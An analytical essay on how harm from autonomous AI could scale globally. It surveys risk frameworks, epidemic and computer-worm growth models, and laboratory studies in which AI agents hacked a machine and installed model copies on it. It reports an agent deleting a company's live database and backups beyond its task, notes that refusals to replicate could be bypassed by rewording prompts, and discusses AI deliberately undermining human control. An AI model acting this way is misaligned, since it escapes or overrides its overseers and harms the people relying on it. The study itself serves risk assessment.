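# How harm from autonomous AI could grow from local to global: replication, institutional leverage and capability gain

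## What does it mean for a catastrophe to scale?

A global catastrophe is an event that kills or gravely harms people across the whole world. A few kinds, such as a large asteroid impact, would be global almost immediately. Most harms start in one place, and people contain nearly all of them there. Scaling is the growth of a harm from local to global damage. Researchers have studied it mainly in epidemics, wars and natural disasters. It is less obvious how damage done by autonomous AI agents could grow. These are AI systems that plan and take many steps with software tools without a person approving each one.

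In April 2026 an agent of this kind deleted the working data of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their business. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) gives the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent's two parts came from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the model, the trained AI that works out the next step. The code editor Cursor supplied the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act as an agent. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test version of the company's systems, when it found a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took about nine seconds and removed the live database and its volume-level backups. Crane said the disruption lasted 30 hours.

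Abdelwahab (2026), an engineer at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* how one command could delete so much. The agent found an access token, in effect a password for programs, on the user's machine. The token gave access to the customer's entire account, far more than the job required. Railway's interface for programs deleted the volume immediately, although a person who deleted it through the dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. It has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs.

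The harm stayed with one company and its customers, and restoring a backup undid it. For damage like this to become global, it would have to grow many millions of times over and keep growing while people tried to stop it.

### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), the University of Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg asked why some damaging processes could end in human extinction when the great majority could not. They answered that a process has to get through three phases, each with a layer of defence against it.

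The damage starts in the first phase, called origin, and the defence against it is prevention. People tend to drop or discourage activities that hurt them, so a harmful process must either need little human help or get around this habit. In the second phase, scaling, a catastrophe becomes a global catastrophe. The defence is response. Once people recognise a great harm, they may work together to limit it, so the process must either hinder them or have so much momentum that they can do nothing. The last phase, endgame, leads from global catastrophe to extinction, and the defence is resilience. People live scattered over the planet, some of them out of contact for months or with years of stored food, and a few survivors might rebuild. To cause extinction, a catastrophe must reach everybody or make long-term recovery impossible.

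Each layer has a probability of failing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability p that a given risk causes extinction within some period as

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that it then becomes a global catastrophe, given that it has caused a catastrophe, and e is the probability that it ends in extinction, given that it has become global.

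If, for illustration, c = 0.1, g = 0.2 and e = 0.05, then p is 0.001. Improving response enough to halve g would reduce p to 0.0005, as would halving c or e. Subtracting 0.05 from c would also halve p, but subtracting 0.05 from g would reduce p by only a quarter. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times. For a large asteroid strike, g is close to 1 and very hard to lower, so money for that risk should go to prevention and resilience. Where all three layers have a fair chance of working, diminishing returns favour spreading a large enough budget across them.

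The formula multiplies conditional probabilities, so it holds whether or not the layers are independent. The halving rule also assumes that changing g does not change e, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider interactions between layers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that this assumption can fail if an intervention mostly stops catastrophes from which humanity would have recovered anyway. Suppose that better response halves g in the example above, but only by stopping global catastrophes that humanity would have survived. The remaining ones are then twice as likely to be fatal to humanity, so e rises from 0.05 to 0.1 and p is still 0.001.

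Sienicki and Sienicki also show that a product of this kind leaves out bad outcomes that happen without a catastrophe first. They count the permanent loss of human influence over the future as an existential outcome, alongside extinction. That loss could happen gradually, without a catastrophe, as people delegate more and more, so they add a second term for such outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly restrict their formula to extinction, but anyone who applies it to AI in general will need the extra term.

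Writing on AI uses the word "resilience" a little differently. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) plans for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It also discusses response and resilience, but its resilience includes work done in advance to keep containment of the AI possible, which would mostly lower g in the Oxford scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes societal resilience as a layer of defence in depth. Its examples include screening DNA orders and protocols for responding to cyberattacks, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would probably classify as prevention and response.

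### Large, leverage and cascading risks

The scaling phase determines whether an accident stays local or becomes a global catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks in this phase by how much damage occurs before anyone can respond and by the largest increase in damage in a single step.

A risk is *large* if the damage is already vast when people could first react. An asteroid impact is the standard example. It stays in this class even if people see the asteroid coming, because "response" here means only action taken after some smaller damage has occurred. Early detection counts as an aid to prevention and advance mitigation.

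The authors call it *leverage* when small early damage grows enormously in a few steps. They think leverage points are most common in technical and social systems that people designed to concentrate power or control. One of their examples is a false alarm that sets off a nuclear war, since a few people at the right place in a chain of command can launch a whole arsenal. Another is an attack on a weak point in key global infrastructure.

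If every step is moderate, there must be many of them, and the risk is *cascading*. An epidemic is the typical case. Cascades usually continue without anyone choosing to push them further, although escalating conflicts are an exception. The authors expected that automation might make new kinds of cascade possible by creating larger systems with no person in the loop.

A harm that can grow in larger steps can become global in fewer of them. Suppose a harm first affects ten people and counts as global when it affects a billion, which is growth by a factor of 100 million. If each step can at most double the harm, this takes at least 27 steps. With steps that multiply it by ten, eight are enough, and with steps that multiply it by ten thousand, two are. In general, growth by a factor F in steps no larger than a factor m takes at least log F / log m steps. Each interval between steps is a chance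 to intervene, so a cascading risk normally offers many chances and a leverage risk very few. However, blocking just one step of a leverage risk prevents most of the damage.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set no numerical borders between the classes, but they name three properties that let a cascade continue despite many chances to stop it. The cascade may make cooperation harder, it may go unrecognised for a long time, as with a disease that incubates slowly, or it may unfold on a timescale that prevents an effective response.

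The PocketOS incident fits the scheme on a small scale. It began as an accident, and prevention failed. Inside the company, the damage resembled leverage because one command destroyed both the database and its backups. The harm did not spread beyond the company and its customers.

### Where an AI catastrophe falls

In one of the five worked examples in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. In the paper's summary table, the origin is "unseen" (the few people who set off the catastrophe did not know of the danger), the scaling is "leverage", and the endgame is "agency" (a deliberate actor tries to reach everyone). The text is less definite about scaling, which is leverage if a discrete algorithmic improvement is the trigger, but the risk could instead be "rapidly cascading".

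The same story can be called leverage or a cascade because it leaves open how the system improves. If a single discovery makes a modest system vastly more powerful, that one huge step is leverage. If the system improves through a long series of moderate rounds, each making the next somewhat easier, the growth is a cascade, even if the whole series is quick. The paper recommends finding leverage points in advance to prevent the first, and detecting the growth early and acting soon afterwards to stop the second.

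Their definitions also allow a third answer, which they do not discuss. The two quantities measure damage, but what jumps in the AI story is ability, and a system that has become much more able has not yet hurt anybody. If it did nothing harmful until it could do vast harm, the damage would already be enormous when people could first respond to it, and the risk would be large, in the same class as the asteroid. Noticing the growth in ability beforehand would be like spotting the asteroid through a telescope.

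A fast series of steps can also be hard to distinguish from a single leap. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that what counts as fast depends on how quickly people can respond. A hundred moderate steps that all happen overnight will look like one leap to a response team that starts work in the morning. In financial markets, it took a study of the mechanism to tell the two apart. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Johnson and colleagues (2012), who analysed very rapid price changes driven by trading algorithms, as an example of events too quick for any response. They add that Braun and colleagues (2018) found that most of these "mini flash crashes" came from a single large order rather than a cascade.

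An AI agent might also deliberately work against the response. The Oxford scheme has classes for deliberate harm at the origin, where people intend the damage, and in the endgame, where an actor tries to reach everyone, but none in the scaling phase. Gruetzemacher connects intent to the response by separating adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which comes from dependence on AI or from many systems interacting faster than people can supervise. Two harms that grow in steps of the same size could still differ greatly in how likely people are to stop them, because an adversary adapts to countermeasures, while an accidental process stops once somebody breaks the links that drive it.

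Assigning a catastrophe to a class such as leverage or cascading therefore requires first working out what is growing, what each step consists of, and how long each step takes.

### What carries the harm

An older classification, *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), comes closer to describing mechanisms. It classifies a catastrophe by the critical systems it disrupts (such as food supply), the "global spread mechanism" that carries the disruption around the world, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that let it happen. It treats spread separately because a local failure of a critical system, such as a bad harvest in one region, falls far short of a global catastrophe.

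A catastrophe can scale through three kinds of mechanism: replicators, global natural processes, and human-built networks. Dust from an impact needs only the atmosphere to spread. A modern pandemic combines a biological replicator with a human network, because the pathogen copies itself and air travel carries it between continents. A cyberattack can spread through connected systems at the speed of digital communication, and Avin and colleagues note that a digital replicator, such as a computer worm, could help it spread faster and further. Ideas can also replicate, and designs for a dangerous technology may spread this way.

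Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the two classifications complementary. Their own is based on why response fails, whatever the particular system. Avin and colleagues catalogue what the harm travels through. Their catalogue includes little about the size of the steps, so an analyst cannot distinguish leverage from a cascade with it alone, but using it does require naming the carrier. Weaponised AI is one of its eight example scenarios. Two of its three groups, replicators and networks, suggest ways for harm from AI to spread, but none of the three clearly covers a hazard that becomes more capable over time.

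*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), a newer paper specifically about AI, does not fill the gap. It describes six kinds of risk along seven dimensions (intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order), none of which is scaling. The closest in name, "reach", concerns whether the harm falls on third parties, as pollution does. Cascades and feedback loops come under "linearity", which separates direct chains of cause and effect from tangled ones.

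Chin also draws a pathway from hazard to harm for each risk. The pathway for sudden loss of control begins with an AI that is already superintelligent, meaning far more able than people. The AI then makes bioweapons and drones, and humanity dies out. Chin rates this pathway as linear. That is fair for the pathway as drawn, but most of the growth happens before it begins, during the "fast takeoff" in which the AI becomes superintelligent. Chin rates gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy, as non-linear. Chin acknowledges that each pathway shows only one scenario, and notes that arguments for sudden loss of control typically do not spell out the physical steps.

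Sienicki and Sienicki do spell out steps, but for a different part of the problem. They begin with a local disruption that involves AI and follow it through the dependencies between electricity, communications, transport, finance and health care. Later failures can worsen earlier ones. A communications breakdown, for example, can slow repairs to the communications network itself, and the people responding may lose the ability to coordinate. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who claims a failure will spread must identify the dependencies that transmit the harm and explain why backups, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures would not contain it, because connections alone do not prove that it will spread. That is a sensible standard for every account of how harm from AI might grow, including those unrelated to infrastructure.

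### Three routes for an AI agent

Harm from autonomous AI can grow because there are more agents, because each action has larger effects, or because the agents improve. We can separate these mechanisms by looking at what an agent needs besides its harness, which is weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model) and compute (the hardware and time needed to train or run a model).

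In the *replication* route, an AI sets up working copies of itself on other computers. For each copy, it has to transfer the weights, install a harness and obtain compute. The many copies of a model that companies already run for their customers do not count, because people started them and can stop them. Replication is the route most like an epidemic, and it naturally takes the form of a cascade, in which copies make further copies.

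In *institutional leverage*, organisations, markets or infrastructure that others built multiply the effects of an agent's actions, even if the agent itself does not change. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to one customer's account. If the token had given the same power over the cloud provider's own systems, a similar command could have reached every business that depended on them. An agent can get such access through a mistake or a break-in, but institutions also deliberately hand decisions to AI systems.

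In *capability gain*, an AI becomes more capable, especially by doing AI research that produces better AI. The result may be new weights, a better harness or more efficient use of compute. The agent at PocketOS made its mistake with the abilities it already had. A more capable system could do more with the same access token and might be harder to stop.

The word "leverage" now has two meanings. A leverage risk, in the Oxford classification, is any harm that grows enormously in a few steps, whatever the cause. Institutional leverage is one cause of growth, and it can work in any number of steps. An agent that disabled a provider on which thousands of companies rely would be an example of both. A sudden algorithmic discovery that made an AI vastly more able would be a leverage risk even if no outside institution played a part. If thousands of firms each handed a few more decisions to AI systems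 every year, any resulting harm would grow through institutional leverage, but in moderate steps, which would make it a cascade.

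## How do epidemics, computer worms and physical disasters grow?

Epidemics are the usual example of a cascading risk, and epidemiologists have a simple model of how they grow. Computer scientists borrowed this model to describe worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers through security flaws. Physical disasters such as asteroid impacts need a different model because nothing in them reproduces.

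### The epidemic model

Kermack and McKendrick introduced the model in 1927, and researchers have since applied it to measles, influenza and COVID-19, according to *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*. It divides a population of N people into three groups. S people are susceptible, meaning that they can still catch the disease. I people are infected and can pass it on. Z people are removed, because they have recovered and are immune or because they have died. (Most textbooks write R for this last group, but R is also the symbol for the reproduction number.) In the notation of Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, apart from that letter, the groups change as follows:

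dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dZ/dt = γI

Here β is the number of contacts per day in which an infected person would pass on the disease if the other person were susceptible. Only a fraction S/N of those contacts are with susceptible people, so the I infected people together cause βSI/N new infections a day. People leave the infected group at a rate γ per day, so they stay infectious for 1/γ days on average.

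At the start of an outbreak of a new disease nearly everybody is susceptible. Each case then causes β new infections a day for an average of 1/γ days, or R0 = β/γ in total. This is the basic reproduction number. Later on, the reproduction number is R = R0 × S/N, and the second equation becomes

dI/dt = γ(R − 1)I

The number of infected people rises when R is above 1 and falls when R is below 1. While S/N is close to 1, R hardly changes, so the number infected grows by a fixed proportion each day. This is exponential growth, with a rate r = γ(R0 − 1) and a doubling time of ln 2 / r.

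An epidemic's exponential growth cannot last, because the disease uses up susceptible people. As more contacts are with people who have already had the disease, R, the average number of people each case infects, falls. R0 is the value of R when everyone is susceptible. Once the susceptible share of the population (S/N) drops below 1/R0, each case infects fewer than one other person on average and the epidemic shrinks. It ends because there are no infected people left to spread it, while some of the population is still susceptible.

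*Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves* uses an example with R0 = 2.5, γ = 0.13 per day, a population of 80 million and ten initial cases. With these values, people are infectious for 7.7 days on average. The growth rate is 0.13 × 1.5 = 0.195 per day, so the number infected doubles about every 3.6 days. Ten cases become about 3,500 after 30 days and 1.2 million after 60. Infections peak when 60% of the population has caught the disease, with about 23% infected at that moment. That is enough to cause many more infections as the epidemic declines, and by the end 89% have had the disease.

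How fast a disease spreads depends on both its reproduction number, R, and its generation time, the average time between one case and the cases it produces. Suppose two diseases both have R = 2, but one has a generation time of 3 days and the other 30 days. After a month, the faster one has gone through ten generations and grown about a thousandfold, while the slower one has only doubled. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* points out that R describes spread per generation and contains no information about calendar time.

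The doubling time also depends on how much the individual intervals vary. If every interval is exactly T long, then R0 = e^(rT). *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses this formula. In the example above, where the mean generation time is 7.7 days, the formula would give a doubling time of 5.8 days. The doubling time in the model is actually 3.6 days, because many people pass on the infection soon after catching it, and these early infections compound.

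People can slow or stop the growth by reducing contacts (a lower β), isolating or curing cases sooner (a higher γ), or making people immune before the disease reaches them (a lower S). If a fraction p of the population is immune from the start, R begins at R0(1 − p), which is below 1 when p is greater than the herd immunity threshold of 1 − 1/R0, or 60% in the example.

The equations treat the number of cases as a continuous quantity, which is misleading when there are only a few. Huang and Morris recommend versions that include chance for small populations and early outbreaks. In the simplest of these, an outbreak that starts with one case has a 1/R0 chance of dying out by luck, which is 40% here. The basic model also ignores incubation and assumes that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. *Epidemic interventions* still defends it as a benchmark for more elaborate models,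 particularly in the early exponential phase.

### Physical spread

The reach of an asteroid impact depends mainly on the asteroid's kinetic energy, and the asteroid supplies no more energy after it hits. Avin and colleagues give an object 10 km across as an example of a severe threat. If its density is 3,000 kg per cubic metre and it arrives at 20 km per second, its kinetic energy, ½mv², is about 3 × 10²³ joules, equivalent to about 75 million megatons of TNT. An asteroid half as wide, with the same density and speed, has one eighth of the energy.

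Much of the harm comes later and further away, through dust. Let M be the mass of dust in the air after the impact. If a constant fraction k of it settles each day, then

dM/dt = −kM

Unlike the equation for infected people, this one has no positive term. The dust thins as it spreads, and there is never more of it than the impact threw up. Rain washes low-lying dust out of the air fairly quickly, but dust that rises above the weather stays up long enough for winds to carry it around the world. The disaster's reach therefore depends on how much material the energy lifts, how high it goes and how long it stays there.

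A nuclear winter would work in the same way, with smoke from burning cities in place of dust. Some earlier stages do feed on themselves, since a war can escalate as each side responds to the other, and a fire spreads from building to building until it runs out of fuel. But smoke in the upper atmosphere does not produce more smoke, so the cooling depends on how much smoke gets there.

Avin and colleagues point out that asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight, disrupt food production and cause mass starvation. Ways of producing food without sunlight would help against all three, even once the dust or smoke is in the air.

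### Code Red and Slammer

Computer worms are a good test of epidemic mathematics outside biology, because researchers can measure their spread minute by minute. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) analysed Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Each infected server generated random internet addresses and tried to break into any machine it found there.

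The worm's first version, which appeared on 13 July, had a bug that made its random number generator always start from the same value, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. It spread only linearly and never infected many machines. Exponential growth evidently requires copies to find hosts that other copies have not already reached. A corrected version began to spread on 19 July.

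For this version Staniford and colleagues used the equation

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

where a is the share of vulnerable servers already infected and K is the number of servers that each infected one can find and compromise per hour at the start. It is the epidemic model without removal, with K in place of β and 1 − a in place of S/N. The solution is an S-shaped curve called the logistic:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

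where T is the time at which half of the vulnerable servers are infected. The model assumes that nobody patches or switches off a machine during the outbreak and that all infected machines are equally fast. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to the hourly rate at which the worm's probes reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. They found that K = 1.8 gave a reasonable first approximation, which implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes early on.

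Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted infected machines by monitoring blocks of unused internet addresses that those machines tried to connect to. They found 359,104 infected hosts in less than 14 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. Growth was exponential from about 11:00 to 16:30 UTC and then slowed.

The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as its author had programmed it to. Staniford and colleagues saw the number of copies level off a few hours earlier, and judged that by midnight the worm had found most of the servers it was going to find. Moore and Shannon thought it would have infected more hosts without the cutoff, though at a falling rate. They also noted that people had repaired or isolated some machines during the day, which the logistic model leaves out.

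A few machines with wrong clocks kept Code Red alive, and it spread again on 1 August, with K at about 0.7, down from 1.8. A random probe is less likely to hit a vulnerable server when there are fewer of them, so the drop suggests that a little under 40% of the original number remained vulnerable. Patching had slowed the worm a great deal but had not stopped it. If an infected server spreads the worm for ten hours before somebody cleans it or it shuts down, K = 1.8 gives an R0 of 18. By the herd immunity formula, people would then have to patch about 94% of vulnerable servers in advance to prevent an outbreak. With K = 0.7, R would still be 7, so the worm could still spread.

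The Slammer worm spread much faster than Code Red. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database software through a flaw for which a patch had been available since the previous year. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. The 8.5-second figure comes from a rate of about seven new infections per infected host per minute, so it is strictly the time one copy needs to find one new host. Continuous exponential growth at that rate would double the number of infected machines in about six seconds.

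Code Red spread more slowly than Slammer because it had to open a connection and wait for an answer before it could attack, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed.

The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 hosts and reached more than 90% of all vulnerable ones within ten minutes. For the first few minutes, its spread followed the logistic model very closely. Then its own traffic filled the network, and the copies began to compete for bandwidth. After roughly three minutes they were sending about 55 million probes a second in total, and that rate could hardly rise further. Many network operators blocked the traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did not limit the number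 of infections, because almost all the susceptible machines already had the worm. Slammer carried no destructive payload, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

Both worms chose their targets at random, which is close to the model's assumption that everybody mixes with everybody. Code Red II, released in August 2001, instead picked addresses near its own seven times out of eight, which Staniford and colleagues found much harder to capture in an equation. Nimda, released that September, spread in at least five ways, including by email and through backdoors that Code Red II had left behind.

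Staniford and colleagues also worked out what a more careful worm writer could do. The first 10,000 or so infections take up most of the time in an outbreak, so the writer could skip that phase by preparing a list of likely targets beforehand. They estimated that with a list covering the whole internet, a worm could reach its vulnerable population in tens of seconds. They considered a slow worm dangerous too, because if it hid in normal traffic, it might take control of ten million machines before anyone noticed.

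### WannaCry and NotPetya

The best-known recent worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, both spread in 2017 and used EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the method that April. Microsoft had issued a patch on 14 March, about two months before WannaCry and more than three before NotPetya, but many organisations had not installed it.

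WannaCry began to spread on the morning of 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer, demanded a ransom and searched for more machines to infect, and it disrupted hospitals across Britain. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, describes how it was stopped. Hutchins noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address to track the infected machines, as he routinely did with such addresses. Each copy of WannaCry checked whether the address answered before doing any damage, and shut down if it did, so registering it stopped the attack. Hutchins established this only later that day. He suspected that the worm's creators had meant the check to avoid analysis by researchers, whose test systems often answer requests for any address.

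The kill switch worked because every copy contained the same check, and Hutchins warned that someone could remove the check and start again. New versions with different addresses appeared within about a day, but researchers quickly registered those too. Other attackers flooded the original address with traffic, and the worm would have resumed if they had knocked it offline. *WannaCry* (2017), published by Kryptos Logic, where Hutchins worked, estimates that the ransomware disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the switch took effect. The switch did not close the underlying flaw, which required a patch, so WannaCry went on to break into another two to three million systems, though without harming them. In testimony to the US House Science Committee, the firm gave a higher figure of one to two million systems affected in the hours before the switch.

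Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, use a figure of about 230,000 WannaCry infections in the seven hours before the kill switch and put the damage at $1–4 billion. They calculate that if there had been no kill switch or patch and infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, WannaCry would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers after another 13 hours and done $3.9 trillion of damage. They consider this far too high, since growth would have slowed and defenders would have reacted. They estimate that a worst-case version of either 2017 worm would have done on the order of $100 billion of damage.

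The doubling time is a weak point of that calculation. At 1.2 hours per doubling, seven hours of growth multiplies infections by only 57, so WannaCry would have had to start on about 4,000 machines to reach 230,000. Either it started on many machines or it spread faster at first. Halstead and Righetti support the claim that growth was exponential by citing *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022), which used data from 15 runs of WannaCry on virtual machines in a local network. Those runs are good evidence of how the program behaves, but not of how fast it spread across the internet.

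Chernikova and colleagues found that infected machines paused between attacks for very irregular lengths of time. A model with an extra "dormant" state, from which machines later resume spreading the infection, fitted the data better than the standard model. In their equations, dormant machines always become active again, so the pauses slow growth by lengthening the generation time but do not change R0.

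Russia released NotPetya in June, aiming it at Ukraine. It looked like ransomware but wiped disks, and victims could not recover their files by paying. Unlike WannaCry, it used EternalBlue only to spread within networks, not between them. That limited its reach, but it still spread beyond Ukraine. It entered the shipping company Maersk's networks, for example, through a single computer in the company's Ukrainian operation that ran the Ukrainian accounting program M.E.Doc.

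The estimate of around 670,000 infections, three quarters of them in Ukraine, comes from one anonymous expert. The damage is somewhat better documented. Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who found that eight firms outside Ukraine lost $1.8 billion directly and that their downstream customers lost $7.3 billion in revenue. From this, Halstead and Righetti conclude that the total was on the order of $10 billion. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP, gave them $2.6 billion. If the larger figure is right, most of the measured loss fell on companies that the worm never infected.

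### What the models assume

These models rest on four assumptions, and an AI agent that copies itself might not satisfy any of them.

- The thing that spreads has no aims. Dust, viruses and Slammer do not change course because people are trying to stop them. The people behind a worm can do so, as the new versions of WannaCry showed, but the equations do not include them.
- The method of spread is fixed or evolves slowly. Code Red tried the same flaw on every server, so one patch protected against every copy. A virus can mutate, but usually over many generations, which is why epidemiologists can often treat β as constant for a time.
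- The spreader does not choose its hosts. Winds carry dust wherever they blow, and the basic epidemic model makes every contact equally likely. Code Red II's preference for nearby addresses was already enough to complicate the mathematics, although it was only a fixed rule.
- Damage is roughly proportional to the number of cases or to the energy released. Halstead and Righetti doubt this even for ordinary worms. A company may have to close once a tenth of its computers are infected, so the other nine tenths add less harm. NotPetya's supply-chain losses are an error in the other direction, since a count of infected machines misses them entirely.

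## Can AI systems copy themselves across computers today?

An AI model is far bigger than a computer worm. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much as the Slammer worm. AI agents have still copied models of this size between machines in laboratory experiments, some of which required the agent to break into the second machine first. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case outside a laboratory.

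*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI's capability to replicate from its propensity to do so. Capability is easier to measure, because researchers can tell a system to copy itself and see whether it succeeds. But success is only weak evidence that the system would copy itself without being told to.

### What a copy needs

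An agent needs its model's weights to make a working copy of itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen, so an agent that runs on one can either send the files from its own machine or download them from a public site. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, run on servers their companies control. An agent built on one of them cannot normally access its own weights and would have to steal them.

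The copy also needs a harness and a machine that can run the model. For most capable models, that means a server with GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The agent has to rent such a machine, find one unprotected or break into one. The copy then has to keep running, although the machine may restart or its owner may notice the extra load. To spread further, the copy must be able to repeat all of these steps.

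Some things can spread through AI systems without copying a model's weights. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a "worm" made only of text, which AI applications passed to one another while each kept using its existing model. An agent could also copy just its harness and instructions and keep calling a company's model over the internet. The company could stop all the copies by closing the accounts they use, which is why most research on replication concentrates on the weights.

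### RepliBench

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began by testing the component skills of self-replication separately. Its benchmark, *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, has 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of the system that holds them, replicating onto new compute, and persisting there for long periods.

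The best model in the published results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This measure is generous, because an agent that succeeds in 7% of its attempts has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. The leading models did well at obtaining compute, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but badly at installing themselves on that compute and staying there.

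AISI cautioned that an agent able to do every component task might still fail at the whole job. If an attempt has four stages and each succeeds half the time, only one attempt in 16 gets through all of them, though an agent that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better. Black and colleagues concluded that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. They were right about the improvement, since AISI's measure of the capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

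### Copying with access already granted

In *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication. They asked each of 32 AI systems to create a separate, running copy of itself with the same functions, without telling it how, and ran ten trials per model. Eleven succeeded. Some of these used models with as few as 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a good home computer. Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate for one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-32B.

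These systems already had access to the place where the copy would go, so they did not have to break into anything. They mostly had to find the right files, copy them and start a program, which is the kind of work language-model agents do every day. An earlier experiment by the same group took only about 30 steps. The Fudan results are therefore good evidence that freely available models could install themselves by early 2025, but they don't show whether those models could reach a machine whose owner wanted to keep them out.

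### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether AI agents could break into another computer and copy themselves onto it. Air and colleagues published the experiments in May 2026. A basic run used two isolated containers, which behave like separate computers. One held the agent and the other held a web application with a single planted security flaw. The researchers instructed the agent to break in, find login details and set up a copy of the model and its harness on the target. The agent had to work out for itself what the flaw was and how to move and install the files. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

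The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% |
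| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2–18% for Opus 4 and 65–90% for Opus 4.6, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, even though the samples are small.

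Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 at moving a very large set of files and getting the software to run on an unfamiliar machine. Better hacking does not explain the improvement, at least against targets this weak, because Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. Yet Opus 4 transferred the weights in only eight of those runs and had a working copy in two. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of its 37 runs but ended with only six working copies.

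The Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves. They had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install. The 81% therefore measures how often Opus 4.6 could install a different model on a machine it had broken into. The copy would be less capable at this task than Opus 4.6, because it would be a Qwen model, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. The figures for the Qwen models, which are lower, do measure self-copying.

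Success rates are lower if refusals count as failures. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 runs in this first test, which puts its success rate at 7%. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its rate falls from 33% to 15%. However, the refusals were inconsistent, and describing the task differently in the prompt could avoid them. Anyone with an open model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

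### Copies of copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They saved the copies that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had made and set them to attack another machine with a different flaw. The success rate was 19% for the first hop, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, again without refusals. If the agents had one attempt at each hop, and the hops were independent, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three.

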